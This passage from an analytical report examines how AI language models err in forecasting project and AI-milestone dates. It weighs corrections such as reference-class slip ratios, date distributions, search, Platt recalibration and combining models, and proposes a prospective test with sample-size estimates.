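A user who has read that models predict that scientific advances will come later than they do might move all of a model's AI forecasts earlier, while someone who knows about construction overruns might move them all later. Either correction would make some forecasts more accurate and others less accurate.

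Suppose a model says that a new data centre will open in 20 months and that a benchmark score will arrive in 20 months. The data centre takes 28 months and the score takes 14. The first forecast is 8 months too early and the second 6 months too late, so the average error is only one month. Two possible corrections have these effects:

| Correction | Data centre forecast | Error | Benchmark forecast | Error |
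|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 8 months too early | 20 months | 6 months too late |
| Multiply both by 1.4 | 28 months | None | 28 months | 14 months too late |
| Multiply both by 0.7 | 14 months | 14 months too early | 14 months | None |

A correction that makes one forecast exactly right makes the other much worse. The direction of error also varies within the four kinds. In 2025, people's forecasts were too late for Cybench and too early for SWE-bench. On HLE, the models' errors changed direction between the October forecasts and those for the following April.

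Many questions about AI development combine several kinds of milestone. "When will AI handle half of a bank's customer calls?" depends on a capability, a product release, the bank's decision to use the product, and perhaps a new data centre to run it. If a model gives only one date, its forecast doesn't show which stage it predicts will be slow. A late data centre may delay the product even if the capability arrived early.

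The errors also have different consequences. A regulator that relies on a capability forecast that is too late will have less time to prepare than it planned. A power company that relies on a data centre date that is too early may build capacity that stands idle. On the present evidence, both should treat a model's date as only one estimate among several, particularly for research automation, where no forecaster, human or model, has a track record to check.

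## How can a model's schedule forecast be checked and corrected?

The quickest way to check a model's date is to multiply the planned duration by a typical slip ratio for similar projects and compare the resulting date with the model's. If the model's date is much earlier, there should be a specific reason for the difference. Users can also give the model a reference class, ask for a full distribution of dates, search for the latest official date, recalibrate using past forecasts or combine several models. No published study seems to have tested these corrections on a large set of engineering or mission schedules. Most of the measured effects are small, and nearly all come from yes-or-no questions on many subjects.

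### Supplying a reference class

A user can give a model the record of similar projects, such as the slip ratios of the 200 nuclear projects, and tell it to start from there. Researchers have mostly tested the weaker method of telling the model to recall a record itself. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, now old, using 100 yes-or-no questions. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score compared with just asking the question. Lower scores are better, and the models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

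| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how often such events happen | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning (update a starting probability with evidence) | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only the Bayesian prompt had a statistically significant effect, and it made forecasts worse. The first two prompts also showed significant gains in a simpler analysis, but adding step-by-step reasoning to the second eliminated its gain. Both prompts lowered the average forecast from 45 to 43 percent. That would help a model that expects events too soon, but the change is small compared with the 17-point error in the 2024 Metaculus tournament.

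In its 2026 review, Metaculus reports that 40 percent of the makers of the top 15 bots in autumn 2025 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 percent of makers in the bottom half of the prize winners. Those makers may also have been more careful in other ways.

Giving a model the actual figures should work better than asking it to recall them, since the models in *OptimismBench* repeated any base rate they were given. But somebody still has to choose the reference class, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* says must be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the project. For the 60-month plan discussed earlier, different classes gave median finishing dates from 2033 to 2042.

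Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that adjusting a reference class forecast can bring back the original bias. A model given both the record of past projects and a persuasive plan may produce reasons why this project is different. The user can ask for one date based only on the record and a second with each adjustment explained, then reject the weak adjustments.

The slip ratio should be applied to the plan, not to the model's forecast. Suppose a model has already allowed for delay and forecasts 78 months for the 60-month plan. Multiplying that forecast by the nuclear median ratio of 1.4 counts delay twice and gives 109 months, whereas multiplying the plan by 1.4 gives 84.

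### Asking for a full distribution of dates

A user can ask a model for the dates by which a project has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of finishing, rather than a single date, and for the chance that it never finishes. For example, a model might give January 2033 as the 50 percent date for the nuclear waste store and January 2035 as the 90 percent date. Only 20 percent of past nuclear projects finished by the equivalent of the first date, and fewer than 75 percent by the equivalent of the second. Judged by those projects, both dates are too early.

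Across many projects, the same answers show whether a model's forecasts are too early or overconfident. About half the projects should finish by their 50 percent dates. If only a fifth do, the forecasts are too early. If about half do, but many more than 20 percent finish outside the range between their 10 and 90 percent dates, the ranges are too narrow.

There is some evidence that models now produce reasonable distributions. Metaculus's numerical questions require forecasters to give a distribution, and Metaculus found that the bot team beat the professionals on them by 3.5 points in spring 2026, after losing by 23 points a year earlier. The comparison covers only 21 questions, on subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver.

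Asking a model for a distribution of finish dates reveals a bias but doesn't remove it, because every date in the distribution can be too early. The answers may also be inconsistent, as some models' forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam were. A user can check that the probability of finishing never falls as the date gets later, and can ask separately how likely the work is to be finished by a given deadline to see whether the answer matches the distribution.

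### Searching for the latest official date

Search has the largest measured effect of these corrections, at least for events in the near future. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On past questions from ForecastBench, the system's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.123 without search, 0.117 when the model wrote three searches in advance, and 0.114 when the model could choose new searches based on what it had found.

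They also tested the system on 64 live prediction-market questions, which ruled out leaked answers. It scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. These questions all closed within about eleven days, so recent news mattered a great deal. Search would probably help much less with forecasting the completion of a bridge due in 2032.

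Alur and colleagues describe a prediction market on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk said it would come out just after 4 July. The market's probability jumped to between 95 and 99 percent, and the question resolved yes in July. The announcement was strong evidence because the deadline left nearly six months for delays. It would have been much weaker evidence for a release by 5 July.

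The forecaster should therefore search for when the organisation announced the date, how it worded the announcement and which dates it gave before. The forecaster can then correct the date using slip ratios from projects at the same stage of planning. Without this correction, the forecast keeps whatever optimism is in the official date.

### Recalibrating on past forecasts

Recalibration compares a model's past probabilities with what happened and applies the same correction to new ones. A common method, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability:

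new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The number b moves every forecast in the same direction. The number a moves forecasts away from 50 percent if it is above 1 and towards 50 percent if it is below 1.

In 2024, events to which the bot team gave a 29 percent chance happened 12 percent of the time. The log-odds of these percentages are −0.90 and −1.99, so with a = 1 the correction needs b = −1.10, which divides the odds by three. A forecast of 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1, then becomes 0.5 to 1, or 33 percent.

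But a different correction fits the same evidence. With b = 0 and a = 2.2, 29 percent also becomes 12 percent, while 60 percent rises:

| Original forecast | Shift (a = 1, b = −1.10) | Stretch (a = 2.2, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 12% | 12% |
| 60% | 33% | 71% |
| 80% | 57% | 96% |

The shift suits a model that expects events too soon, and the stretch suits one that keeps its forecasts too close to 50 percent. A tester also needs results for forecasts above 50 percent to tell which correction is right.

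Alur and colleagues found that models were too cautious, so they moved each forecast away from 50 percent by raising its odds to the power of √3 (about 1.73). This improved their Brier score on past questions from 0.114 to 0.108. For a model that expects launches too soon, the same correction would make some errors worse, since it raises a 60 percent chance of launching by the deadline to 67 percent. Metaculus fitted a correction to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 and gained 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

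### Why a learned correction may not transfer

A correction fitted to one set of questions often works less well on another. Platt scaling improved the score by 0.0069 when Alur and colleagues fitted it to questions from the same benchmark, but by 0.0036 when they fitted it to a different set. A more flexible method, which can fit any rising curve, improved the score by 0.0043 and 0.0006 respectively.

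One reason is that the share of events that happen varies. It was 20 percent in one Metaculus tournament and 33 percent in a later one. Suppose a bot's forecasts for events that happen have the same distribution in both tournaments, and so do its forecasts for events that don't. A shift fitted to the first tournament would make the bot's odds in the second too low by a factor of two.

A correction that suits one model can make another's forecasts worse. Suppose a second model gives launches a 12 percent chance and 29 percent of them happen in time. Dividing the odds by three lowers its forecasts, which are already too low, to 4 percent. The part of its Brier score due to bias doubles from about 0.03 to 0.06. The kind of task matters too. A correction that lengthens forecasts for launches would worsen the GPT models' estimates for their own short tasks, which were already too long in Garikaparthi's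 experiments.

Prompts fitted to past questions have the same problem. In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025), Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, used a program to find prompts that improved a model's forecasts, then tested them on 230 other questions. Always answering 50 percent would score 0, and the best possible score was 38.8. The best prompt raised GPT-4.1's score from 15.0 to 21.5. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 20.3 to between 16 and 18 with prompts fitted to it, though the margins of error overlapped. The prompts fitted to GPT-4.1 also seemed to help two other OpenAI models but harm DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

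Even GPT-4.1's gain from the fitted prompt didn't last. Metaculus reported that in a live tournament in autumn 2025, the model averaged 2.8 points a question with that prompt and 4.7 with the ordinary one. This may be partly because Wilson's test had scored forecasts against Metaculus users' predictions rather than actual outcomes.

Small samples add to the risk. The 12 percent figure is based on only about three events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 percent, and the right correction could be anything from none to dividing the odds by about 15. A user should fit corrections separately for each model and kind of project, test them on later forecasts, and refit them when the model changes.

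### Combining models

Averaging several forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that shows exactly how much it can help:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and their mean. Suppose three models forecast 24, 28 and 32 months for a project that takes 36. Their squared errors average 74.7 and their spread is 10.7, so the squared error of the combined forecast is the difference, 64. The combined forecast is therefore off by 8 months, which is the models' average bias. If the forecasts had been 28, 36 and 44 months, averaging would have removed the whole error.

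Averaging repeated forecasts from one model mostly removes random variation between its answers. Alur and colleagues improved their Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114 by averaging ten runs. Combining different models helps more if their forecasts differ. Aitchison and colleagues compared 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, and the best combination used four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 reduced accuracy the most, although it was only third best by itself, because its forecasts differed more from the others'. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same 113 questions they scored it on, so its advantage is probably overstated.

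Adding forecasters doesn't always help. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten leading bots all did about equally well against professional forecasters, while larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how far models share errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 Metaculus questions, and the correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models probably knew from training raised the average slightly, to 0.78. If k models have equally large errors with correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent models:

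k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For three models with ρ = 0.77, the formula gives about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the formula's limit as the number of models grows.

The correlation exaggerates how alike the models' judgments are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so the same outcome is part of all three models' errors. If half the events happened, two programs that independently picked random probabilities between 0 and 100 percent would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. Much of the 0.77 may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict any single event.

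The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models gave events too high a probability on average, by 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. The average excess was largest on technology questions, at 25 points, but there were only 24 of them. Averaging the three models' forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points. If models forecast launches too early because they rely on the same official dates, adding another such model won't help.

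Combining a model's forecast with one from a different kind of source may be more useful. On a set of prediction-market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better), but a mixture of one-third system and two-thirds market scored 0.106. For a project without a market, a user could average the model's date with the one from the slip-ratio rule, although nobody seems to have tested this.

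### A test that would settle the main question

Malberg and colleagues compared answers with and without the overrun record but had no real completion times. A decisive test would add them, using projects whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, shows why this matters. Across 254 prediction-market questions, the leading models' apparent advantage over small ones shrank from 35.8 to 8.9 percent when only questions resolved after every model's training cutoff counted. The test could work like this:

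1. Take every project on a public list as it is announced or approved, such as space missions, product releases and roads. Adding only projects already under way would include too many slow ones, because they stay on the list longest.
2. Record the official date, the stage of planning and exactly what counts as finished.
3. Ask each model for a distribution of dates in separate sessions. One version gives the project's details and official date. A second adds the slip ratios of similar projects measured from the same stage, and a third also tells the model to apply them.
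4. Calculate the dates given by the slip-ratio rule, and store all the forecasts before any outcome is known.
5. At a fixed later date, divide each project's actual duration by the model's median forecast. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early.
6. Keep unfinished projects in the analysis with the Kaplan–Meier method, which avoids selection by occurrence. Cancelled projects need a separate count.

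The results would distinguish the main possibilities:

| Without the record | With the record | With an instruction to apply it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | Too early | Too early | Planning fallacy, with no simple remedy |
| Too early | Too early | About right | Planning fallacy in ordinary use, with a known remedy |
| Too early | About right | About right | The model lacked the record or did not recall it |
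| About right | About right | About right | No planning fallacy |

Comparing a model's forecasts with the official dates would show whether it just repeats those dates. If it is also less accurate than the slip-ratio rule, people should use the rule instead.

The number of projects depends on how small a bias the test needs to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of finished projects is roughly

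n = 7.85 × (s / d)²

where d is the natural logarithm of the average ratio and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the individual ratios. Suppose individual ratios typically vary by a factor of two, so s = 0.69. Suppose also that a third of the projects are still unfinished at the end, and that projects come in groups of five from the same organisation, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group. That correlation multiplies the number needed by 1.8.

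| Projects take longer than forecast by | Finished, independent projects needed | Total projects needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33 | about 90 |
| 20% | 113 | about 300 |
| 10% | 415 | about 1,100 |

About 300 projects would therefore be a reasonable target for each model. That is far more than the 18 in GAO's latest NASA assessment, so the test would have to combine several kinds of project. Checking for a 20 percent bias within each kind would take about 300 projects of that kind.

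The tester could see on the first day whether the record changes a model's dates, because that doesn't require knowing when the projects finish. For launches and product releases, the tester could find out within a year or two whether the changes made the dates more accurate, but large construction projects would take much longer. The models tested would be out of date by the time those projects finished, so the tester should ask each new model to forecast the projects still unfinished and count its forecasts from that day.
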